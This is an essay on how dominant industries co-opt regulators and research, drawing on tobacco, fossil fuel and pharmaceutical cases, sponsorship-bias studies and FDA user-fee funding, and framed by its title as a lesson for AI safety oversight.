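# How dominant companies co-opt their regulators and critics, and what this means for AI safety

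## What co-optation is and how to tell it from ordinary influence

Co-optation means drawing a potential opponent into an organisation's own funding, membership or decisions so that the opponent stops being a threat. Regulatory capture is a related but narrower idea, in which an industry causes its regulator to shift lastingly away from the public interest and towards the industry. Sociologists developed the idea of co-optation, while economists and political scientists developed the idea of capture, mostly from studies of railways, trucking, airlines and banks.

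Companies that can do serious harm usually have overseers, outside bodies that check them, such as regulators, standards committees, evaluators, research institutes and campaign groups. Incumbents, the companies that already dominate a market and have the most to lose or gain from new rules, have often paid for those bodies, staffed them or written their rules. Researchers are now studying whether something similar is happening with AI. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts on this question.

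Capture is hard to recognise because a healthy regulator does much of what a captured one does. It meets companies, reads their data, hires their former employees and sometimes changes its mind after hearing them out. It needs this contact because companies often know things about their products that nobody else knows, and it would write worse rules without that knowledge. Contact between the two sides is therefore weak evidence of capture. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, calls the idea of capture "much-abused" and asks for more rigour from those who use it.

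### Real power and the appearance of it

The classic account of co-optation is *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) by the American sociologist Philip Selznick. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) counts it as one of his two most-cited works. Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor farming region. The agency prided itself on working through local institutions. Selznick argued that this also served to protect the agency, because an organisation under threat takes outsiders into its leadership or policy-making as a means of "averting threats to its stability or existence".

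Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives seats, titles and some administrative work to people whose consent it wants, but keeps the decisions for itself. He classed the Tennessee Valley's voluntary farmers' associations as an example. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives a real say to people strong enough to hurt it, usually without saying so publicly. The Tennessee Valley Authority did this when it handed its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their advisory services, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, the lobby of the better-off farmers. The agency got political protection in return, but it also ended up defending its new allies' positions, even against other federal agencies that served poorer farmers.

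One test of an overseer is whether the outsiders could have changed a decision, and whether they ever have. A board that can stop a product launch has some real power, but an advisory board that the company may ignore has only the appearance of it. Co-optation can also change the party that starts it. In Tennessee, the public body invited outside interests in, and they influenced its policy.

Later evidence fits this. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* uses five years of performance data from 500 organisations to argue that partners in public-sector networks can tilt an organisation's work towards its more advantaged clients. This finding is about public services and their users, so it applies to companies and their regulators only by analogy.

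### From Stigler to cultural capture

Suspicion of regulators predates the theory. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He thought it wiser "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". He wrote that the Commission would satisfy the public's wish for supervision, though that supervision would be almost entirely nominal, and that it would adopt the railroads' view as it aged.

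The economist George Stigler turned the suspicion into a general claim in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that regulation is, as a rule, acquired by the industry and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

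Stigler's mechanism, which ProMarket (2021) traces to the economist Mancur Olson, depends on who finds it worthwhile to organise. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers one dollar each and brings four companies 25 million dollars each. No customer will spend an afternoon fighting over a dollar, but each company will spend a few million on lobbyists, campaign contributions and jobs for retiring officials. Stigler had in mind rules that keep competitors out, such as occupational licences and weight limits on trucks.

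Some parts of Stigler's theory have held up better than others. A ProMarket assessment fifty years on lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. A deeper problem is that Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from its effects. Almost any regulation benefits someone, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them, whether or not they influenced the rule.

Stigler's officials respond to votes, money and jobs, but later writers described ways in which an honest official might also end up favoring industry. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) describes one of them. US agencies must consider whatever outsiders submit on a proposed rule, and the law doesn't limit how much they can submit, so companies gain by sending too much. As the file grows more technical, only well-informed insiders can follow it, and groups with few staff drop out. Wagner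 (2011) adds that courts developed several of the doctrines that cause this problem in order to make agency decisions more open.

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that officials are more likely to adopt a view when it comes from someone they see as one of their own, someone of higher status, or someone they meet socially. Experiments support each mechanism. In one experiment on status, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but in fact more or less at random, and other players then offered the stars more money.

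American bank regulators before the 2008 crisis met all of Kwak's conditions. They shared careers and acquaintances with bankers, whose industry had wealth, glamour and Nobel laureates on its side. Consumer groups could not match the bankers' access to regulators. In early 2011 the chairman of the US derivatives regulator said his agency had held 475 meetings in five months, and guessed that more than 90 per cent were with large institutions or corporations.

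The experiments show that people behave this way, but they can't show that this behavior changed any particular rule. Kwak (2016) "completely" concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, noting that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient explanations and that nobody has data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

### What it would take to prove capture

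The most careful attempt at a standard of proof comes from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. In Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, they ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

- a stated model of the public interest, specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong
- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
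- deliberate action by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

This standard requires more than a motive or proof that an industry benefited from a rule. Olney's letter also fails to meet it, although scholars have quoted the letter for decades. The letter records a prediction about the Commission by one man with a stake in the matter, and contains no evidence of what the Commission later did.

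In a hypothetical case, three companies make most of a country's gas heaters, and the fumes kill 200 people a year. The safety agency finds in its own study that an emissions limit of 10 units would cut deaths to 40 a year at modest cost, and it proposes that limit. The companies then meet with the agency thirty times. The agency sets the final limit at 25 units, which the companies' newer models already satisfy, and deaths fall to 110 a year.

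These facts give a critic grounds for suspicion, but not proof. The agency's study is a model of the public interest, and the move from 10 to 25 looks like a shift away from it. But the makers may have used those meetings to show that a limit of 10 would price poor families out of gas and back to coal stoves, which kill more people. In that case, they persuaded the agency of something true, and the public gained. Or a new minister may have promised cheap heating and would have loosened the limit whatever the makers did. To prove co-optation, the critic needs something like a memo in which the makers plan to hide accident data, together with dated drafts of the rule that change after each meeting.

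Suppose the critic finds all that, but the rule still saves 90 lives a year instead of the 160 it should have saved. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture: industry influence has reduced the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no rule. If the rule also cancelled stricter limits already in force in several large cities, so that deaths rose to 230, it would be strongly captured, because the public would be better off without it. Weak capture calls for repair, while the remedy for strong capture is to abolish the rule or replace both it and the agency. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation, perhaps all of it, is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

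They also distinguish the kind of capture that worried Stigler, in which incumbents obtain rules that shut out rivals, from what they call corrosive capture, in which companies get existing rules weakened or left unenforced. Most complaints in recent decades have been about the corrosive kind.

One objection to Carpenter and Moss's definition is that hardly any case meets it. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that Carpenter and Moss can't name a case that satisfies it without controversy. Their nearest candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline business until its abolition, and even there they say proof of industry action is hard to find.

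Co-optation is hard to tell from ordinary influence, usually because people can disagree about what serves the public interest. Kwak gives the example of a 1990s lawsuit over Citibank's late fees. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed such fees as interest, which put the bank under South Dakota's lenient law. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. Although the episode looks terrible, one can argue in good faith that sparing banks fifty sets of state rules makes credit cheaper for everyone.

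Carpenter and Moss accept that their high standard of proof will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are more common. That standard seems right for scholarship. But someone who has to decide this year whether to rely on an overseer can't wait for decisive documents, which may take decades to surface, if they exist. It is sensible to reserve "proved" for cases that meet the high standard, allow a weaker verdict of "plausible", and give equal attention to overseers that took industry money or advice but stayed independent.

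### Why new technologies raise the risk

Several of the mechanisms above get stronger during a technological transition, when a new technology displaces or remakes an old one while its rules, measures and body of experts are still developing. The companies building the technology employ most of the people who understand it, so regulators depend on them for facts and often for staff. Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity of its own, because officials who can't judge the argument fall back on judging the person who makes it.

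Measures of AI safety are also unsettled, so whoever proposes a test has a large say in what counts as safe. The lack of an accepted measure of harm makes capture harder to prove, because critics have no firm model of the public interest to compare a policy against.

Early rules tend to last. In an example Carpenter and Moss discuss, large textile firms stopped trying to change the US limits on cotton dust in mills once they had paid to comply. The economist W. Kip Viscusi attributed this to the cost of compliance, which made it harder for new firms to enter the market. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support would explain it equally well. Whichever explanation is right, a company that shapes the first version of a rule can expect to benefit for a long time.

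In 2014 Frank Geels, who studies transitions to low-carbon energy, used examples from British electricity to describe four forms of resistance by incumbents. Instrumental resistance is the direct use of money, staff and access. Discursive resistance tries to shape how people see the problem, for instance as one of keeping the lights on. Material resistance means improving the old technology, or promising to. Institutional resistance relies on government habits and procedures that already favour the established firms. Geels concluded that the persistence of coal, gas and nuclear was cancelling out the gains from renewables. Coal's persistence had limits, though, since Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024. Ford and Newell, in *Regime resistance and accommodation*, add that incumbents combine resistance with accommodation, making some concessions to protect their position elsewhere.

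Geels's incumbents were defending an old product. An incumbent can also make the new one, as drug companies do with new medicines and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do with AI. Such a company has no reason to stop the transition, but it has a stake in what the first rules require and who checks compliance.

### How the record became known

Much of what we know about these methods comes from the internal documents of one industry, tobacco. In 1998 the large American cigarette companies settled lawsuits brought by US states, and the settlements required them to publish documents that lawyers had obtained during the litigation. The University of California, San Francisco, keeps millions of these documents in a searchable archive. They include budgets, strategy memos and plans such as Philip Morris's Project Sunrise, which aimed to divide the company's opponents. Such documents provide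 direct evidence of what a company intended and did, which research on capture usually lacks.

Released internal documents also skew comparisons between industries. Tobacco companies look uniquely bad partly because outsiders have read theirs. An industry that has never faced a comparable release will have fewer proven cases of co-optation, but that alone doesn't show whether it behaved better.

Three industries provide most of the evidence. Cigarette makers began defending an old and very profitable product after researchers tied it to lung cancer in the early 1950s, and in 2006 a US federal court found that the main companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about it. Coal, oil and gas companies are also defending an old product, and the transition away from it is still under way. The evidence on them is less complete and comes from company papers, journalists' investigations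 and lawsuits, many of which are unresolved.

Pharmaceutical companies mostly sell new products, which a regulator must approve first, and they run most of the trials the regulator relies on. Many trials have a published record, so researchers can compare company-funded studies with others without waiting for a leak. Of the three industries, this one is the most similar to AI, where developers also make the new product and hold most of the data about it.

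Outsiders can draw a set of warning signs from these histories, meaning arrangements visible from outside that accompanied a loss of independence in documented cases. A warning sign does not prove that a body has lost its independence, partly because independent bodies can have the same arrangement. Suppose some funding arrangement turned up in eight of every ten captured bodies and in four of every ten independent ones. Someone who put the chance of capture at 20 per cent before learning of the arrangement should then raise it to about 33 per cent, which justifies a closer look but not much more. In practice, nobody has the figure for independent bodies, because lawyers and historians have mostly investigated where they already suspected something.

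## How paying for research changes what is studied and found

Regulators, courts and journalists get most of their knowledge of a product's dangers from research. A company that influences the research can therefore influence all three without approaching them. The sponsorship effect is the tendency of studies to favour their sponsors more than similar studies paid for by others do.

A sponsor can affect a study's results without committing fraud. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways a drug company can affect a result, including how it frames the question, designs the study, analyzes the data and chooses which results to report. The tobacco industry's record shows that a company can also affect results earlier, by choosing who does the research.

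### The tobacco companies' research council

In late 1953, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The firm's head, John W. Hill, persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* reports that Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, whose offices were one floor below the firm's in the Empire State Building.

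On 4 January 1954 the committee published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans, according to *TIRC Announced*, a page in the California tobacco archive. In the text, which PBS has reproduced, the companies said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They accepted people's health as "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to cooperate with those who protect it. An earlier draft also promised never to make and sell a product shown to cause serious illness, but someone struck that sentence out, according to *The Frank Statement original draft*, an entry in SourceWatch, a wiki critical of corporate public relations.

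The committee promised its grant-holders "complete scientific freedom". SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* calls this partly true but misleading, since a funder that picks friendly scientists who want further grants doesn't need to interfere. Some of the money did pay for ordinary science. The University of Minnesota had done millions of dollars' worth of studies for the council since 1956. Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco funds school research* reported in 1998 that even the industry's critics described the grant board the university dealt with as independent. Sound research could still help the companies, because the Frank Statement had said that lung cancer had many possible causes, and each study of another possible cause fitted that message.

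The council had a second channel, called the Special Projects, in which lawyers chose the work. The US Department of Justice (2003) argued in its case against the companies that lawyers recommended these projects, six cigarette makers approved them, and lawyers then administered them. The court largely accepted this account. Judge Gladys Kessler found in 2006 that the companies had developed the projects jointly with the council and their trade association, a finding quoted in SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*. She treated the projects as joint research directed by executives and lawyers. From 1969 to 1989, one of the lawyers' special accounts paid expert witnesses willing to prepare statements or consult, especially on matters before Congress and regulators.

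This proves that the companies used the council to protect themselves and that lawyers picked part of its research. It is harder to say how much the council delayed regulation, because the companies were also lobbying, advertising and fighting lawsuits in the same years. The 1998 settlement with the states dissolved the council, and Kessler's 2006 ruling barred US tobacco companies from re-creating it, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts.

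### Where a sponsor can act

A company that fears the answer to one question can pay for work on another. The US sugar industry created a research foundation in 1943, and in 1954 the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* compares two American public programmes that both industries had reason to like. The dental research institute looked for ways to reduce sugar's harm to teeth, and the National Cancer Institute looked for a safe cigarette. The cancer institute put tobacco company representatives on its planning committee because they knew the product and would have to make any safer version. That was reasonable, but a programme to make cigarettes safer threatened sales less than a programme to get people to stop smoking.

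Oil companies have paid for whole research centres, and this has influenced which questions the centres study. *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues, 2024) describes the anthropologist Bret Gustafson's count of 82 publications from industry-sponsored energy centres at Rice University and Oxford. Of these, 74 concerned financial markets, geopolitical disputes and security, and 5 concerned renewable energy. Even if all 82 were accurate, a reader who relied on them would learn little about the alternatives to oil and gas.

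The choice of researcher matters as much. Hiltner and colleagues quote a 1978 manual that advised industries facing regulation to identify the leading experts in a field and hire them as consultants or give them grants. It warned that "the experts themselves must not recognize that they have lost their objectivity". The manual shows that the idea was circulating, but not that any particular company followed it.

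In 1997 Exxon was appealing a $5 billion award of punitive damages over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Punitive damages are an extra sum a court can impose for especially harmful conduct. Exxon paid a Harvard law professor to write about why such awards are inappropriate. The legal scholar Shireen Barday later examined law review articles from 1992 to 2007 that discussed punitive damages and acknowledged outside funding. Articles with university or government funding overwhelmingly defended punitive damages, while those with corporate funding argued against them. Courts at every level cited the Exxon-funded articles. Exxon's lawyers cited them too, without mentioning that Exxon had paid for them.

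A sponsor can design a study to favor its product even if every number in the published paper is correct. A new painkiller, for example, will look better against a placebo or too small a dose of an older drug than against the older drug at full strength. The choice of what to measure can have the same effect. In the early 1980s, several companies were selling drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, on the theory that this would prevent heart attacks. Researchers needed only days or weeks to test whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, but they needed years and far more money to test whether it kept patients alive.

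*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) reports that the manufacturers convened a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate these medicines. One speaker called it "unreasonably expensive" to measure whether a drug prevented cardiac deaths, and explained how to measure irregular heartbeats instead. The companies kept funding studies that used this measure, and it gradually became the field's default. Researchers eventually ran a large trial that counted deaths, giving about 1,500 heart attack survivors either one of two such drugs or a placebo. According to Wiki Journal Club, 8.3 per cent of patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 3.5 per cent on placebo, even though the drugs had suppressed the irregular beats as intended. One estimate is that this class of drug caused tens of thousands of deaths or more.

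Once a trial is under way, the sponsor usually holds the data. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009, along with their protocols. Only one trial had its data entered by academic authors without the sponsor or a contractor taking part.

Sponsors can be just as involved in university research outside medicine. Emails released under a freedom of information request showed that the Canadian coal company TransAlta helped assign, review and publicise research by Warren Kindzierski, a public health professor at the University of Alberta. He asked the company for comments on his proposals and drafts. He concluded, contradicting earlier research, that coal plants did not harm local residents' health. The work was not peer reviewed, and TransAlta,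 several mayors and the head of the national coal association used it to lobby the province against phasing out coal power. Of the fossil fuel cases, this one comes closest to proving that a sponsor changed the findings, because the emails show what the company did at each step, though not what Kindzierski would have concluded without its involvement.

Companies can also write the publication themselves. In 1983 and 1986, the International Advertising Association issued reports on tobacco advertising bans that named J. J. Boddewyn as the author but were ghost-written by British American Tobacco. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* notes that neither report disclosed Boddewyn's ties to the industry. In 1989 he wrote in a journal, "I am biased because I have served as a paid expert witness".

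Unpublished studies are harder to trace than studies with a hidden author, so many countries and journals now require companies to register drug trials in advance.

### Measurements in tobacco and medicine

To measure how common the sponsorship effect is, researchers compare sponsored work with other work on the same subject. A list of cases can't show this, because people collect the bad ones.

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Because reviews summarise existing studies, their authors all had much the same evidence to work from. Of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry affiliations, 29 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After accounting for each article's quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and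 Bero found that the authors' affiliation was the only factor associated with the conclusion.

Of 31 review articles by authors affiliated with the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) found no harm, compared with 10 of 75 (13%) by other authors. Affiliated authors were therefore about seven times as likely to find no harm. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that they were "88 times more likely", which is a common misreading of an odds ratio, in this case one adjusted for other factors. Three quarters of the articles didn't disclose their funding, so most readers had no way of noticing the pattern.

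Researchers have measured the effects of funding most extensively in medicine. In 2017, Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and three colleagues reviewed this research for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covers 75 papers, each of which compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together, the papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

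Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent trials favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 company trials did. The review provided very little evidence about harms, because only four papers covered them and the confidence interval was wide (0.64 to 2.93).

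One innocent explanation for part of this gap is that companies drop weak drugs early, so the ones they put through large trials may be better than the average drug a university tests. But better drugs would not explain why the review also found that written conclusions agreed with the results less often in sponsored studies (ratio 0.83, from six papers). The conclusions of sponsored papers seem to have been more favorable than their results justified.

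Cochrane's reviewers also checked for the usual technical faults. Sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients randomly, following them up or reporting the outcomes they had planned, and they were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment. An editor or regulator who relied on those checks would therefore miss the bias. The review does not establish the source of the bias, but the choices of question and comparison treatment are obvious candidates because the checks don't cover them.

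Bero told reporters that the review provided "definitive evidence" of bias, but the review rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. A sponsorship effect in medicine seems well established to us, in that many studies have found one, but its size and causes are less certain.

### Natural gas and university energy centres

Energy policy has no equivalent of the clinical trial, so researchers have had to look for bias in the wording of reports. In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, Almond, Du and Papp (2022) studied 26 centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They used VADER, a program that scores how positive or negative a text is from a list of words with preset values, on 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources.

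Three centres, at Columbia, MIT and Stanford, received particularly large donations from oil and gas companies. Their reports were more positive about natural gas than about renewables, and about as positive about gas as publications by the American Gas Association. Centres that depended less on such money wrote more positively about solar and hydro power than about gas. The three centres also wrote more positively when they named companies that funded them. Only 23 per cent of their reports from 2009 to 2020 explicitly acknowledged their funding.

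Columbia's centre disputes nearly all of this. Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, begin with the tool. VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence, whatever the sentence implies about gas. They gave it "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas", and it returned a strongly positive score. About a third of the 1,556 "sentences" from Columbia's reports were not proper sentences at all but scraps of tables, page headers and the like, and VADER scored almost 80 per cent of those as positive. When they put the same 1,556 items to ChatGPT and asked about the attitude to gas in particular, the results changed a good deal:

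| Attitude to natural gas | VADER | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68% | 24% |
| Neutral | 16% | 65% |
| Negative | 16% | 11% |

They also object to the comparison because Columbia's centre writes about geopolitics and markets, while many of the others write about sustainability and the environment. And they accuse Almond and his co-authors of passing over two awkward results: the fossil-funded centres were not similarly positive about oil, from which most of the donors earn more than from gas, and the other centres were more positive about gas than about wind. In *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025), the centre adds that donors' gifts are for general use and that it clearly marks the rare sponsored project.

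Bordoff runs the centre under criticism, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the arguments can be checked. The complaint about VADER is correct, and it means the scores can't be used to measure how much anyone likes gas. It is a weaker objection to the comparison between centres. If VADER rates every centre's sentences too positively, all the scores rise and the gap between them stays the same, unless its errors affect some centres more than others. Bordoff and Heal reran only Columbia's sentences, so they can't say whether the gap would remain with a better tool.

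The objection about subject matter seems stronger. A sentence about "peace and stability" in the Middle East gets a positive score from a word list, and a centre that studies energy security will write many such sentences about gas and few about solar panels. A centre that thanks its donors in its acknowledgements will also score as more favourable towards them.

Funders' influence on these centres is plausible but unproven, because even a perfect measure of tone would not show what caused it. Money may change what researchers write, companies may give to centres that already favour gas, or a centre's subject may explain both the funding and the tone. Bordoff and Heal point out that Almond and his co-authors acknowledge having no causal evidence. The natural test would be to compare each centre's tone before and after its first large gift, but most centres don't publish the dates and amounts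 of their gifts.

The 2024 review by Hiltner and colleagues shows how little other evidence there is. They searched for work on fossil fuel companies' ties to universities in four countries and found 35 publications, 21 of them reports by campaign groups, students and other civil society authors. Only seven of the roughly 14,000 articles they found on funding and bias in one large database mentioned fossil fuels. One report they cover traced at least $770 million in donations to US universities between 2010 and 2020 from six fossil fuel companies and their associated foundations and allies. Hiltner and colleagues conclude that the ties are widespread but that causal evidence of bias is limited. In Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is 'Embedded' Across Academia*, co-author Geoffrey Supran says that conflicts of interest are "not necessarily implied bias".

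### How honest researchers can produce a biased literature

The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner argue that industry money can bias the research literature through a process they call industrial selection, even if it never changes a researcher's views. People who take industry money often say that it has never changed theirs, and they may well be right.

Their main example is the heart drugs. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed in good faith about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to limit treatment to high-risk patients and to count deaths. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were building their reputations by measuring heartbeats, and the companies approached researchers like them. Morganroth's views did not change after he took the money. Winkle changed his mind when he noticed potentially deadly side effects. He began testing the drugs more rigorously,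 and the companies cancelled his contracts. The researchers who kept their funding published a great deal, and so went on to write textbooks, organise symposia and sit on the regulator's advisory panels.

Holman and Bruner then built a computer model to see whether selection alone could do this. In their simulations, 20 researchers choose repeatedly between two options, such as giving a drug or withholding it. Withholding the drug succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and giving it succeeds 45 per cent of the time. But the researchers use different methods, so each sees slightly different success rates, and some use methods that make the drug look better than it is. All of them update their beliefs correctly on their own and their colleagues' results, and money never affects their judgement.

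Now and then a newcomer replaces one of the researchers and copies the methods of an existing one. The chance of copying any one researcher equals that researcher's share of all the experiments, so those who run the most experiments are the most likely to be copied. All the company can do is find researchers whose methods make the drug look better than it is by more than some margin, and pay for them to run more experiments.

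Even modest funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced that likelihood further. If everyone used the same method, the company had nobody to select, so its money had no such effect.

To take a simpler example, suppose 100 researchers study a product that causes harm. Half of them use a sensitive test that finds the harm 80 per cent of the time, and half use a weaker test that finds it 20 per cent of the time. Each publishes one study per round, so at first 50 per cent of studies report harm. A sponsor then pays the researchers using the weaker test enough to double their output. After each round, a new generation of researchers replaces the old one and adopts each test in proportion to the number of published studies that used it.

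| | Researchers with the sensitive test | Their studies | Studies with the weaker test | Studies that find harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sponsor | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Round 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 40% |
| Round 2 | 33 | 33 | 133 | 32% |
| Round 3 | 20 | 20 | 160 | 27% |

In this example, the product is just as harmful in the third round as it was at the start. Nobody cheats, hides a result or changes an opinion, and every paper could include an accurate funding statement.

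If the sponsor withdraws after the third round, the share of studies finding harm stays at 27 per cent, because the next generation of researchers copies the methods in the journals and about 11 in 100 use the sensitive test. Something similar happened with the heart drugs, where researchers without industry funding also adopted the heartbeat measure. Comparisons like Cochrane's could therefore understate the effect of company money, because they measure the gap between sponsored and independent studies, and that gap shrinks if independent researchers adopt the sponsors' methods.

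Public funding can make matters worse. In Holman and Bruner's model, a public agency that supported the most productive researchers ended up giving extra money to the ones the company had already made productive. In the example above, an agency that doubled the output of whoever published most would bring findings of harm down to 32 per cent in the first round instead of the second. The group did much better when the agency ignored company-funded work in judging applicants. Holman and Bruner expect opposition to such a rule, which would require a public body to disregard honest research.

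The model shows that selection alone can bias a field, but not how often it does. Unlike real researchers, those in the model never ask why their colleagues get different results. In the heart drug case, researchers eventually ran the trial that counted deaths, and many industry-funded scientists took leading roles in it. The model's fit with the heart drug history is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Holman and Bruner designed the model with that history in mind.

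### Warning signs in funded research

Company money is too common to be much of a warning sign by itself, and some bodies that take it, such as the Health Effects Institute, which car makers help to pay for, have kept their independence. The documented cases point to more particular arrangements:

- The company, its lawyers or its publicists choose the projects or the researchers. This is the most serious of the signs, because a lawyer preparing for a trial has no reason to pay for a study that might help the other side.
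- The sponsor reviews drafts, controls the data or can stop paying when it is unhappy. Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, had the right to end its funding of a University of Calgary centre at any time if dissatisfied with it. Sponsor control of data is so common in drug trials that there it hardly separates good studies from bad.
- A well-funded programme seldom studies the product's harms or the alternatives to it.
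- A field settles on a quick, cheap measure that companies prefer, although a slower and more direct measure of harm exists. Cost alone can explain this, so it matters whether anybody is still paying for the slower one.
- Researchers lose their funding after they report unwelcome results, as Winkle did.
- The company cites research in court or to lawmakers without mentioning that it paid for it.
- The institution will not publish the amounts, dates and conditions of its funding.

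Secrecy about funding is the easiest of these to observe and probably the least informative, since universities habitually keep funding details private. Alumni campaigners asked 104 Harvard departments, institutes and schools whether they took fossil fuel money, and 12 told them. Emily Eaton, a co-author of the 2024 review, spent more than three years trying to find out from her employer, the University of Regina, who funded its fossil fuel and climate research. The university refused even after the provincial privacy commissioner recommended disclosure, and it released the documents in April 2021 only because a court had ruled against it.

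## Regulators that depend on industry fees, revenue and staff

A regulator needs money and people who understand the product it regulates. If both come mainly from the industry, the regulator has something to lose by displeasing it, even when no official takes a bribe. Drug regulators are the best-documented example because they publish their accounts and researchers can track drugs after approval.

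### Drug user fees

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained less about the drugs it rejected than about the years it took to decide. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their products. In return for these user fees, the FDA accepted deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes this as a bargain from which drug companies and organised patient groups both expected to gain. If the FDA decided fewer than nine in ten applications on time, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff.

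The FDA gains almost no extra revenue by approving one more drug. A company pays the application fee when it applies, whatever the outcome. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, the agency pools the fees, and a formula in the law sets the total to be raised each year before the agency calculates what each company owes.

The FDA depends instead on the industry as a whole, and this matters most when the fee law comes up for renewal every five years. The current law expires on 30 September 2027. If Congress doesn't renew it, the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees, as the trade association BIO (2026) points out in arguing for renewal.

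Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets out what the agency will do with the money and how fast. Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*, reports that the latest letter took 127 negotiating sessions. The two sides went through it almost line by line. In one set of FDA minutes, industry proposes a revision to the draft and the agency agrees. Patient and consumer groups had separate consultation meetings. At the sixth, in April 2026, FDA officials gave consumer groups an overview of the proposed agreement, and the groups raised concerns about public health outcomes and independent researchers' access to data, according to an FDA summary (2026). The seventh lasted half an hour and was held to confirm that the negotiations had ended.

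Industry can also win substantive changes in these talks. The FDA had sought a $10 million penalty for companies that first test a new drug in humans overseas. BioCentury (2026) reported that by April 2026 the draft instead offered a $2 million fee cut to companies that run those first human trials in the United States. The public got its chance to comment in August, after the letter was drafted, and the FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. Congress can still change the deal, but the expiry date will be approaching.

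In 2025, fees paid for 77 per cent of what the FDA spent on reviewing prescription drugs. The European Union's regulator, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), gets about 91.5 per cent of its whole 2026 budget from fees, according to EMA's *Funding*. For the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the journalist Maryanne Demasi put the share at 86 per cent in a 2022 investigation for the *BMJ*. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the American one covers only prescription drug review, and fees supply about half of the FDA's total budget, which also covers food.

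The share of US drug regulation funded by industry fees has grown because Congress has not increased its own contribution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026), taxpayer funding for the human drugs programme was $689 million in 2021 and $685 million in 2026, while fees rose from $1,308 million to $1,813 million.

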